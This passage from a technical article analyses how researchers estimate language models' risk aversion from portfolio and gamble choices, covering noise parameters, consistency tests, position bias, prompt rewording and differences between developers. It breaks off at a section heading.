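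The certainty equivalent, which is the sure return with the same V as the portfolio, may be easier to picture. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, V is 10 − 1,000β, so the certainty equivalent is the return c that solves c − βc² = 10 − 1,000β.

- With β = 0.003, near the lower end of the estimates, the portfolio is worth a sure return of about 7.2%, a risk premium of 28%.
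- With β = 0.007, the estimate for GPT-4o, it is worth about 3.1%, a premium of 69%.
- With β = 0.0114, it is worth about −1.4%, so Ministral 3 8B would rather hold cash that earns nothing.

So a difference of a few thousandths in β can determine whether a model would choose a risky portfolio or a savings account paying 5%. These values assume that the quadratic function is exactly right, and the conversion becomes less reliable as the portfolio gets riskier.

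### What the scale parameter absorbs

A low κ can mean that a model answers randomly, or that the researcher has fitted the wrong utility function. Suppose a model always picks the portfolio with the higher ratio of expected return to standard deviation. It chooses an expected return of 12% with a deviation of 35% over 6% with a deviation of 20%, which requires a β below 0.0064. It also chooses 4% with a deviation of 10% over 7% with a deviation of 20%, which requires a β above 0.0090. No single β allows both choices, so the estimator has to treat at least one as an error and gives a finite κ, even though the model always follows its own rule.

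In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) fit random utility models to portfolio choices from four studies. They find that the noise parameter absorbs systematic behaviour that the fitted preferences cannot represent, so it does not measure inconsistency alone.

The open-weight models show something similar. Their logits are fixed for a given prompt, so any scatter around the regression line is misfit, not chance. On the menus that Buchanan and Foster selected for estimation, the quadratic formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit gaps. On menus drawn at random from the same grid, it explains between 48% and 71%. We would expect some of the drop, because the selected menus have larger contrasts, which make the same misfit a smaller share of the variation. But κ was also 7% to 47% higher on the random menus for all seven models. One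 explanation is that logit gaps grow less than in proportion to differences in utility, so menus with large contrasts give a shallower slope.

The estimates of β were much steadier, changing by no more than 12% in any of the seven models. Ministral 3 8B remained the most risk-averse, with a β of 0.0114 on the selected menus and 0.0100 on the random ones. The quadratic formula seems to summarise the trade-off between return and risk fairly well, even where it misses much of the detail. Comparing values of κ from studies with different menus would be unwise.

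Misfit is harder to detect in sampled answers. Suppose ten menus have the same utility gap. One model picks the risky option 70% of the time on each menu, and another always picks it on seven menus and never on the other three. The likelihood above gives both models the same κ, even though the second model's answer to each menu never changes. It also treats the second model's 20 identical answers to a menu as 20 independent pieces of evidence about its preferences, which makes the standard errors too small.

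Claude 4.6 Sonnet may be a case of this. It has the poorest fit of the five API models and a low κ of 0.284, but when Buchanan and Foster offered it two identical portfolios, it gave the same letter almost every time. A model that was only noisy would have split its answers. The constant in the estimator can account for an average bias towards one label, but not for a bias that varies between menus. This variation can be large among the open-weight models. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect of the label A was 0.30 logits on the selected menus and −0.97 on the random ones.

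### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

With quadratic utility, the utility gap is Δμ − βΔR, so whenever B is the riskier option, a higher β makes the gap smaller and B less likely to be chosen. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proves that the standard combination of constant relative risk aversion and random utility does not guarantee this useful property.

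Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. For several values of r, the table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent and how often the logit rule predicts the gamble will be chosen, with the noise held constant at τ = 1.

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Predicted share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
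| 0.19 | $4.96 | 49% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

The gamble gets steadily worse in the second column as risk aversion rises, but the predicted share falls only until r reaches about 0.75 and then climbs back towards 50%. This happens because the scale of utility changes with r. At r = 2 the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 are −1, −0.2 and −0.017, and at r = 5 all three lie between −0.25 and 0. The differences shrink towards zero while the shocks stay the same size, so the model predicts that a person who would strongly dislike the gamble still chooses it close to half the time.

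Estimates from this model can go wrong in two ways. Someone who takes the gamble 33% of the time fits both r = 2 and r = 0.32, so the share may not determine r. The predicted share is also lowest, at 22%, when r = 0.75, so someone who always refuses the gamble would get an estimate of 0.75, however risk averse they are. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, provided neither gamble dominates the other.

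The turning point can occur at a low level of risk aversion, even with ordinary experimental payoffs. It occurs at r = 0.29 in a choice between a lottery with even chances of 3,850 or 100 and one with even chances of 2,000 or 1,600. This choice has the same form as a row of Holt and Laury's list. When Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated risk aversion from the choices of 253 people, they got 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with an alternative without a turning point. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

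Their alternative, the random parameter model, adds the noise to r instead of to the utilities. The chooser in the example gambles whenever r plus the shock is below 0.19. With logistic shocks of scale 1, the predicted share of gambles is 36% at r = 0.75 and 14% at r = 2, and it keeps falling as r rises further. This is an awkward description of a language model that answers directly, though, because the sampling software adds randomness at the logits, not to the model's risk aversion.

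*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) narrows the criticism by arguing that a more risk-averse person should not always be expected to choose the safer option more often. Suppose one lottery pays $10 or $40 with even chances, and another is the same except that the $40 is replaced by an even chance of $20 or $60. A moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the first. Someone who cares almost exclusively about the worst outcome is nearly indifferent, because the worst outcome is $10 in both. A good model of choice should reflect this weaker preference.

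This defence does not cover the $5 example, where the safe option is a sure amount and the strength of the preference in money (the $5 minus the certainty equivalent) rises from $2.20 at r = 0.5 to $3.89 at r = 2. Keffert and Schweizer show that adding the noise to certainty equivalents instead of utilities works properly when one option is a sure amount, but works for two risky lotteries only with a different utility function, constant absolute risk aversion.

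A simpler remedy is to estimate the size of the noise along with r. In data from an earlier experiment, Keffert and Schweizer found that assuming the same noise for everyone compressed the individual estimates of r into a narrow range, whereas estimating a separate noise parameter for each person gave values of r mostly in line with those from other models. Conte and Hey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *REDRUM*. If a change in r shrinks all utility differences by the same factor, a precision parameter estimated jointly with r compensates for the change.

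A single noise parameter can distort the results when tasks differ in scale. Multiplying every payoff by 100 divides the utility differences by 100 when r = 2, but multiplies them by 10 when r = 0.5. A study that fits one level of noise to questions about both pocket money and life savings could therefore mistake a change in payoff scale for a change in how consistently the language model chooses.

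Buchanan and Foster cite Apesteguia and Ballester's result as a reason for using a utility that is linear in β. They also estimate κ separately for each model, so their estimates avoid the problem on both counts.

### Models that never waver

Estimating β and κ from sampled answers requires some inconsistency in the model's answers. Suppose a model always picks B on the first of the two menus above and always picks A on the second. The first choice means that β is below 0.0064, and the second means that it is above 0.0035. Every value in between explains the answers equally well, so picking any one of them as the estimate is arbitrary. The likelihood keeps rising with κ, because a larger κ makes these answers more certain, so the best estimate of κ is infinite.

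Adding menus with break-even values between 0.0035 and 0.0064 would narrow the interval, but repeating the same two menus would not. The token ladder in the previous section had the same limitation.

This problem is largely absent with open-weight models, because researchers can read their logits directly. A logit gap of 7 between two options gives the preferred one a probability of 99.9%, and a gap of 14 gives it 99.9999%. Twenty sampled answers would almost certainly look the same in both cases, but a regression on the logits uses the full difference between the gaps.

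The difficulty is likely to grow for API models as they reason more. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models write out their reasoning before answering, κ rose in all four. It went from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.311 to 0.608 in Qwen3-8B.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, show what can happen when researchers fit a richer theory to nearly deterministic models. They asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of prospects, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, in versions with gains and with losses. They then fitted two forms of prospect theory to the choices. Both include an exponent on payoffs, where values below 1 indicate risk aversion and values above 1 indicate risk seeking. Both also have parameters for probability weighting and for decisiveness, which plays the role of κ. To avoid numerical problems, they kept every parameter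 between 0.01 and 1,000.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the decisiveness estimate for gains reached 1,000, the upper limit the researchers had set. It would presumably have kept rising without that limit, so it is not a real measurement. The exponent was 0.87 in one form of the theory and 1.33 in the other. The first would make GPT-5.1 risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, yet both forms fit its choices almost perfectly. The weighting parameter also changed, from 0.81 to 1.16, which offset the difference in the exponent.

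The reported confidence intervals also suggest problems with the fits. In the first form, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's exponent runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate itself, 0.87. The researchers built the interval by refitting the theory to simulated answers, and the refits apparently converged on the other solution. Several intervals for decisiveness have zero width, such as 832 to 832 for DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because changing decisiveness barely affected the fit, so the search never moved from its starting value, rather than because the estimates are perfectly precise.

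The study used only three basic pairs of prospects, too few to estimate the exponent precisely. If a chooser takes the higher expected payoff in all three and doesn't distort probabilities, its exponent could be anywhere between about 0.73 and 1.24. If the weighting parameter can vary too, the range is wider.

Fixing the noise in advance makes the estimates worse. When Ge and colleagues held decisiveness at 1 in one variant and estimated the other parameters, GPT-5.1's exponent came out at 338, because the theory could fit such consistent answers only with an extreme exponent.

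Loss aversion cannot be estimated separately from decisiveness when all the payoffs on a menu are losses. The loss-aversion parameter then multiplies every value, so the choice depends on the two parameters only through their product, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the predicted choice unchanged. In the form of the theory that includes loss aversion, its estimate was 1,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 and 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the three models made similar choices. These estimates carry almost no information about the models' attitudes to loss, even though they range widely and are far from the average of 1.955 in studies of people.

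Ge and colleagues recognise most of this. They prefer the form of the theory without a loss-aversion parameter, and they advise readers to rely on broad comparisons instead of precise estimates. Their finding that reasoning models choose more consistently than conversational ones is visible in the raw choices, so it does not depend on the fitted exponents. Anyone who wants to rank near-deterministic models by risk aversion would do better to report the range of parameter values consistent with each model's choices.

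### The limits of quadratic utility

In Buchanan and Foster's own utility function, utility falls once the return passes 1/(2β), the defect mentioned earlier. With their estimates, the turning point is at about 167% for β = 0.003, 71% for GPT-4o (β = 0.007) and 44% for Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114). Taken literally, the last figure means that a gain of 73% has no more utility for Ministral than one of 15%, since the two are equally far from the peak.

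The low turning points matter because the menus imply returns above them. The riskiest portfolio has an expected return of 18% and a standard deviation of 55%, so a return one standard deviation above the average is 73%. If its returns follow a bell curve, about a third are above Ministral's turning point and about a sixth are above GPT-4o's. It seems unlikely that either model treats extra profit as harmful, but the menus can't test this because they don't list individual outcomes.

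Quadratic utility also overstates how much large risks reduce a portfolio's value. An investor with logarithmic utility values the earlier example, an even chance of gaining 40% or losing 20%, at about 5.8%. A quadratic investor with β = 0.005, who has the same relative risk aversion at a return of zero, values it at 5.1%, which is reasonably close. For the riskiest portfolio on the menu, which also has two equally likely returns, the logarithmic investor's value is 4.4% and the quadratic investor's is 1.3%.

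So β is best read as how much extra return it takes for a model to choose a portfolio with more variance, within the range of returns and deviations on the menus. This reading holds even if the quadratic assumption about individual outcomes is false, but the conversions into relative risk aversion and certainty equivalents require that assumption to be at least approximately true. These conversions are therefore more reliable for the less averse models and the safer portfolios than for Ministral 3 8B or a deviation of 55%.

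Researchers can also measure a model's risk preferences without a utility function. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Google's Gemma 2 9B made 3,000 choices between gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the researchers kept the gamble the model had picked and paired it with a new one with random probabilities. Over many rounds, the chosen gambles cluster around the probabilities the model favours, and their density shows its preferences.

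The procedure does not assume that utility is quadratic, or even that it increases with money. It does assume that choices follow the logit rule and that the model's utilities stay the same from one comparison to the next, because the density is proportional to the exponential of utility only under these conditions. The result is a map rather than a single number, so comparing two models means comparing their maps, and 3,000 choices gave only a smoothed version of one map.

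## Whether the choices are consistent and survive rewording

An estimator returns a value of β for any set of answers, even answers that no single attitude to risk could produce. If a model chooses portfolio X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, no utility function can fit all three choices, because X would need more utility than itself. The estimator would still return a β, with a low κ to account for the contradiction.

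A model can also choose consistently within one questionnaire but differently when the researcher rephrases it. In that case, β describes the model's choices under one wording and poorly predicts what the model would choose for a user who words the question differently.

### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models six tests, each scored on an index from 0 to 1. In every test that compares two different portfolios, they first corrected for position bias by combining each menu with its mirrored version. These scores therefore reflect a model's choices across both orders, whereas a user normally sees the answer to only one.

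Completeness is the probability that the model answers with a permitted letter. Eight models score 0.996 or more, the two Claude models about 0.97, Llama 3.1 8B 0.902 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.758. A low score is weak evidence about a model's risk preferences, because some of the missing probability may fall on harmless formatting characters.

To test reflexivity, Buchanan and Foster offered models each of 170 portfolios against an exact copy of itself, with the two labelled A and B. A model that responded only to the portfolios would pick each letter equally often. The index is twice the share of the less popular letter, so Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.836 means it picked one letter about 58% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.072 means about 96%. Seven of the twelve models score below 0.02. Picking one letter more often is not a serious fault when the portfolios are identical, because neither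 choice is worse, but it matters if the letter also affects choices between portfolios that differ.

The monotonicity test uses menus where one portfolio has both the higher expected return and the lower standard deviation. All twelve models favoured that portfolio every time. The test is easy because a model can pass by comparing two pairs of numbers, without trading return against risk.

To test transitivity, the researchers presented sets of three portfolios in pairs. Whenever a model favoured X over Y and Y over Z, they checked whether it also favoured X over Z. A model that answered at random would pass half the time. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, meaning that about one in seven of its preference chains was circular. In principle, a trader could exploit a circular preference by charging a small fee for each swap until the client had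 the original portfolio back and less money. Some of Claude's circular preferences may be due to sampling error, though. If a model chooses one option in a pair 55% of the time, a sample of 25 answers will show a majority for the other option about 30% of the time.

The continuity test uses a series of portfolios that runs from one the model ranks below a reference portfolio to one it ranks above it. A model passes if it prefers at least one intermediate portfolio to the reference and prefers the reference to at least one other. Every model scores 1.000. But a model that switched halfway along from always rejecting the portfolios to always accepting them would also pass, so the result does not show that preferences change smoothly.

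The last test, independence of irrelevant alternatives, adds a third portfolio that is worse than the other two on both return and risk, which should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The softmax rule does not guarantee this, because the extra option changes the prompt and can change every logit. The index is 1 if the odds are unchanged and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Scores range from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, which would turn an even split into 94 to 6.

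| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
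| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The independence scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on the size of a model's logits as well as on how much the extra option distorts its judgement. Gemma 4's shift is about 2.7 logits, which, divided by its κ of 1.482, is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of expected return. Llama 3.1 8B's shift is only 0.16 logits, but its κ is 0.039, so the equivalent is about 4.2 points. By this rough measure, the useless third option distorted Llama's judgement more than Gemma's, even though Llama has the best score in the table and Gemma the worst. Scores also fell as κ rose in fine-tuned models. Buchanan and Foster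 trained three otherwise identical models to have a κ of 1, 2 and 4, and they scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively.

Buchanan and Foster also write that the independence and reflexivity scores "covary strongly", and suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds fragile. The table gives little support for this, since the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 2 9B are clear exceptions in opposite directions.

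### How often the label decides

Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradicts the argument in their main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the two portfolios are the same. For the seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model favoured the same letter in both orders of a menu, and therefore a different portfolio each time. They used 180 pairs of menus of each kind for each model.

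When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When the higher return came with higher risk, position determined 14% of choices, ranging from 4.4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen3-8B. On menus designed to make the two portfolios equally attractive, position determined 42% of choices, ranging from 26.7% for Gemma 2 to 58.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

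The models had an average preference of 1.8 logits between the portfolios in that last group, compared with 4.2 on the ordinary trade-offs and 6.1 where one portfolio was plainly better. This suggests that many menus in the last group were not ties for the model that answered them. If the portfolios had been exactly tied, the slightest label bias would have decided every choice.

A label that only breaks a tie does not harm the user. The 14% is more of a concern, because a mirrored menu protects the researcher's estimate but not a person who asks once. Judged by the model's own preferences, the harm is limited, since position can decide the choice only when the preference is weaker than the label effect. On the estimation menus, the average label effect was equivalent to about 0.4 points of expected return for Gemma 4 and about 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving up 4.5 points of return because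 of the order of a list would make a model a poor adviser, even if the two portfolios were fairly close.

### Two other wordings of the same menus

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with two other prompts. One replaces the full sentences with a compact listing of each portfolio in the form "expected return = 6%; standard deviation = 20%". The other keeps full sentences but uses neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The numbers and the reference to an annual financial portfolio stay the same. They tested only the seven open-weight models this way, so it is unknown how sensitive the GPT, Claude and Gemini estimates are to wording.

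| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact prompt | β, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse under the original prompt to almost risk-neutral under the compact one. For the previous section's portfolio, with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the equivalent sure return implied by Llama's β rises from about 0.9% to 9.9%. For Ministral, it rises from −1.4% to 5.8%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-8B hardly change, while Qwen3 14B's β nearly doubles between the neutral and the compact prompt. The most risk-averse of the seven models is Ministral,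 Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the prompt.

These changes are far larger than the reported standard errors, which are at most 0.0004, and the effect of drawing a different set of menus, which moved β by no more than 12%. Llama's original estimate rests on only 200 menus because the researchers filtered out the rest, but a random set of 680 gave a similar β of 0.0096. Wording is therefore the main source of uncertainty in these estimates, and the standard errors don't account for it.

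The estimate of β changes most for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, the two models with the lowest κ. Their logits respond weakly to the numbers on the menu, so β is a ratio of two small slopes, and a slight change in either slope can change β a lot. Gemma 4 has the highest κ and one of the most stable estimates of β.

Most of the consistency scores stayed high under all three prompts. Monotonicity was always 1.000, and the lowest transitivity score was 0.890. A model's choices can therefore be consistent under each wording while its risk preferences differ between wordings.

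This qualifies Buchanan and Foster's conclusion that a model's order of preference is fairly stable and only the strength of its preferences varies. In the earlier choice between a 6% return with a 20% deviation and a 12% return with a 35% deviation, the break-even β is about 0.0064. The estimates imply that Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 favour the safer portfolio under the original prompt, but that all seven models favour the riskier one under the neutral prompt.

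### The same questions in Chinese

Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o and o1-mini imitate 997 people from Hong Kong, who had made nine choices between a fixed sum and a gamble that paid 50 or 2,000. They gave the models this survey and the Nanjing survey described earlier in both English and Chinese. They asked each question three times, kept the majority answer, and estimated relative risk aversion, r.

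The Nanjing respondents' answers gave an r of 0.130. GPT-4o's answers gave 0.357 in English and 0.951 in Chinese, roughly the difference between five and seven safe choices on Holt and Laury's list. o1-mini's gave 0.229 in English and 0.250 in Chinese. The Hong Kong respondents' r was 0.765. For Hong Kong, GPT-4o's estimate barely changed between English (1.620) and Chinese (1.654), while o1-mini's fell from 0.509 to 0.390.

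In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompt moved the estimate further from the real respondents' estimate, although most of those respondents had answered in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mainly on English text and miss some linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese. r rose in three comparisons and fell in one, so the Chinese prompt did not consistently make the models more cautious.

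A simpler explanation is that translating the prompt also rewords it. With one prompt in each language, we can't tell whether the language or the phrasing mattered. To separate them, we would need several English and several Chinese versions.

### Asking for reasons first

It seems natural to expect that a model will be less swayed by labels if it has to think before answering. In the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested, the opposite happened. They measured the average logit advantage of the label A with and without written reasoning:

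| Model | β, direct | β, with reasoning | Label effect, direct | Label effect, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The label effect grew in all four models, and in Qwen3-8B it also changed direction. The bias still grows when divided by κ, from about 4.5 to 14.4 points of expected return in Llama and from 1.0 to 1.9 in Qwen, so the rise in κ could explain only part of the increase. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasons may justify the bias instead of correcting it. For example, if a model's reasoning happens to begin with points in favor of option A, that text is part of its input when it chooses.

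Ge and colleagues also asked models for the letter of their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. In most conversational models (those without special training in reasoning), asking for one sentence brought choices closer to those of an expected-value maximiser, and asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The prompt mentions the letter before the explanation, so a model may have chosen before doing any arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish responses in which the model decided first from those in which it explained first.

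Among the models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more than half gave much the same answers under all three instructions. So training a model to reason seems to improve consistency more than asking a model without that training to explain its answers.

### Gains and losses

Ge and colleagues presented every pair of prospects both as gains and as losses, in both orders, and asked each question ten times. For example, the choice between an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 and a sure gain of 3,500 became one between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500.

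Changing the order of the options or switching from gains to losses had almost no effect on the reasoning models' choices but changed the conversational models' choices considerably. The choices of the three leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models. The results for order are easy to interpret because the order of two options is irrelevant to which is better.

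The results for gains and losses are harder to interpret because very different choosers can get a perfect score. A model scores perfectly if it picks an option as a gain exactly as often as it rejects that option as a loss. An expected-value maximiser does this by taking the gamble for gains (4,000 on average, against a sure 3,500) and the sure amount for losses. Someone who fits prospect theory does it by taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, and someone who tosses a coin does it by picking each option half the time.

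A risk-averse person with a concave utility function might well take the sure gain, and would certainly take the sure loss, which is both smaller on average and less risky than the gamble. Choosing the sure option both times scores zero on this pair, even though the choices are consistent. A model that always answers "A" also scores zero. A low score can therefore mean risk aversion or position bias, and a high score doesn't rule out random choice.

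This may explain why the 360 people in the comparison group seemed much less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models did, which surprised the researchers. The fitted decisiveness parameter for people was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which implies that their choices between losses split almost evenly.

GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern, with 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The exact values are unreliable, as the previous section explained, but a value near zero means the fitted theory predicts an even split. The theory has no term for order, so a model that always picked whichever loss came first would produce the same estimate, and GPT-4.1 was not necessarily guessing.

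In another condition, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the stated probabilities. The leading reasoning models changed their choices moderately, while the conversational models changed theirs a great deal and were much less likely to maximise expected value. This is a harder test than rewording because the model has to estimate the odds itself, and a sample of 20 payoffs only approximates them.

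### Four newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues ran a much broader rewording test on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. They used the token ladder described earlier and re-estimated the certainty equivalent after each change.

The researchers tried 37 structural variants of the prompt. Some give the probability as "5 in 10 times", some put the options in a table or a block of code, and others copy the tone of a drill sergeant, a lawyer or a game-show host. Another 31 variants add information, such as "My poker group will see your answer" or "It is a Tuesday." They also swapped the order of the options, changed the format of the reply, and compared showing the eleven sure amounts all at once with showing them one at a time.

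The table gives the largest difference in certainty equivalent, in tokens, within each group of changes. For the structural and added-information variants, it covers only the 80% of estimates that vary least. The first column shows the spread when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Larger numbers mean less stability in every column, although one sentence in the paper describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.

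| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order | Together or separate | Reply format | Structure | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |

Three of the models are almost perfectly stable, although the ladder moves in one-token steps and can miss smaller changes. The figures also exclude the most extreme fifth of the estimates for structure and added information, where any unusual reactions would be.

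Claude Opus 5's estimates vary more than chance would explain. The spread of its answers to repeated prompts implies a standard error of about 0.04 tokens, so chance alone would spread 37 estimates over only about 0.2 tokens. Its largest change, 1.459 tokens, moves the risk premium by about 15 percentage points. That is enough to matter to a user but modest compared with the change in Llama 3.1 8B, whose premium on the 10% portfolio fell from 91% to about 1% when the prompt changed. The comparison is only approximate because the two gambles differ.

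Some of Claude's variation may also be reasonable. Mikaelson and colleagues treat adding the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens" as a structural change, but it is arguably an instruction to care less about risk, which a cautious model could sensibly follow. One change in the added-information group is a statement that the tokens convert into computing credits for the model, which gives it a new reason to care about the outcome.

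### A stable preference or a fixed calculation

The three stable models also choose almost exactly by expected value, and Mikaelson and colleagues think the two are connected. A 50% chance of winning 20 is worth 10 on average however the gamble is worded, so a model that calculates the average and compares it with the sure amount will give the same answer every time. Its stability would then come from arithmetic rather than from a settled attitude to risk.

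Earlier OpenAI models provide some evidence for this. Their certainty equivalents were closer to the risk-neutral value when they could write out their reasoning and when they saw all eleven sure amounts together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare expected values.

A model's choices can survive rewording even when they depart from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded realistic scenarios in which models tended to be risk-averse. In three of them, the bad outcome was simply a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the ladder's length. In three others, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were just as far from expected value in these scenarios, but rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6%.

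The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are stable whenever the scenario points to one clear rule, either to maximise the average or never to risk crossing the threshold. When no rule is obvious, they suggest, the model produces a new choice each time, and small changes in wording can change the result. Six scenarios are too few to establish this, but they show that stability and risk neutrality do not always occur together.

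Arithmetic alone does not seem to explain all of the stable models' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash choose the sure amount when the options tie at 10 tokens. If rewording had reversed that choice, their scores would have jumped by a full token. In most of the variants they did not, so this habit is stable too. It could be a very slight aversion to risk or just a convention for ties.

Expected-value calculations can't explain Buchanan and Foster's results either. Their menus print the expected return, so a model that chose only by expected return could pick the larger number, and its β would be zero. All twelve models had a positive β, which means they give weight to risk when they answer directly. In the open-weight models, at least, how much weight they give it can depend heavily on the wording.

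If a preference is just a disposition to choose, a model that always computes the average payoff and acts on it has a preference, namely risk neutrality. The distinction between a preference and a calculation matters more for prediction, because a rule that a model applies to a game with tokens predicts its other choices only if the model applies the same rule to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, becomes more cautious when the gamble is over large sums of money.

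## Whether the estimates differ between developers

Buchanan and Foster suggest that when a firm chooses a developer's language model to act for it, it also chooses an attitude to risk. They conclude that all twelve of their models are risk-averse, that β varies nearly fourfold, and that the same menu produces different portfolios "depending on which lab's model is asked". The fourfold range comes directly from their estimates, but they did not test the claim about labs by comparing the differences between models from the same developer with the differences between models from different developers.

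### Twelve estimates from six developers

The table groups the estimates by developer, from the lowest average β to the highest. The paper gives four or more decimals for the open-weight models and three for the models accessed through an API.

| Developer | Model | β | Developer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.0045 |
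| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.0054 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.0055 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.007 | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0070 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |

The sample limits the comparison between developers. Buchanan and Foster needed models that were publicly available in June 2026 and would answer with a single token, so they left out models that reason before replying. Their versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and none of the twelve models is among the strongest today. The only Mistral model has 8 billion parameters. The three highest estimates all belong to open-weight models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so an effect of model size could easily be mistaken for a difference between developers.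 But Qwen3-8B is just as small and has the lowest β, so size does not explain all the variation.

The differences between individual models are well supported under the original prompt. For example, the estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ by 0.003. The unrounded gap could be as small as 0.002, but that is still almost three times the largest standard error consistent with the rounded figures.

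Models from the same developer can differ in their risk preferences. In the earlier choice between a 6% return and a riskier 12%, a chooser switches to the safer portfolio once β passes about 0.0064. Based on their estimates, GPT-4o would choose the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini the riskier one, though both come from OpenAI. Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 also fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as do the two Llama models. A client who knew only that a model came from OpenAI, Google or Meta therefore could not have predicted which portfolio it would favour.

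### A rough test of the developer difference

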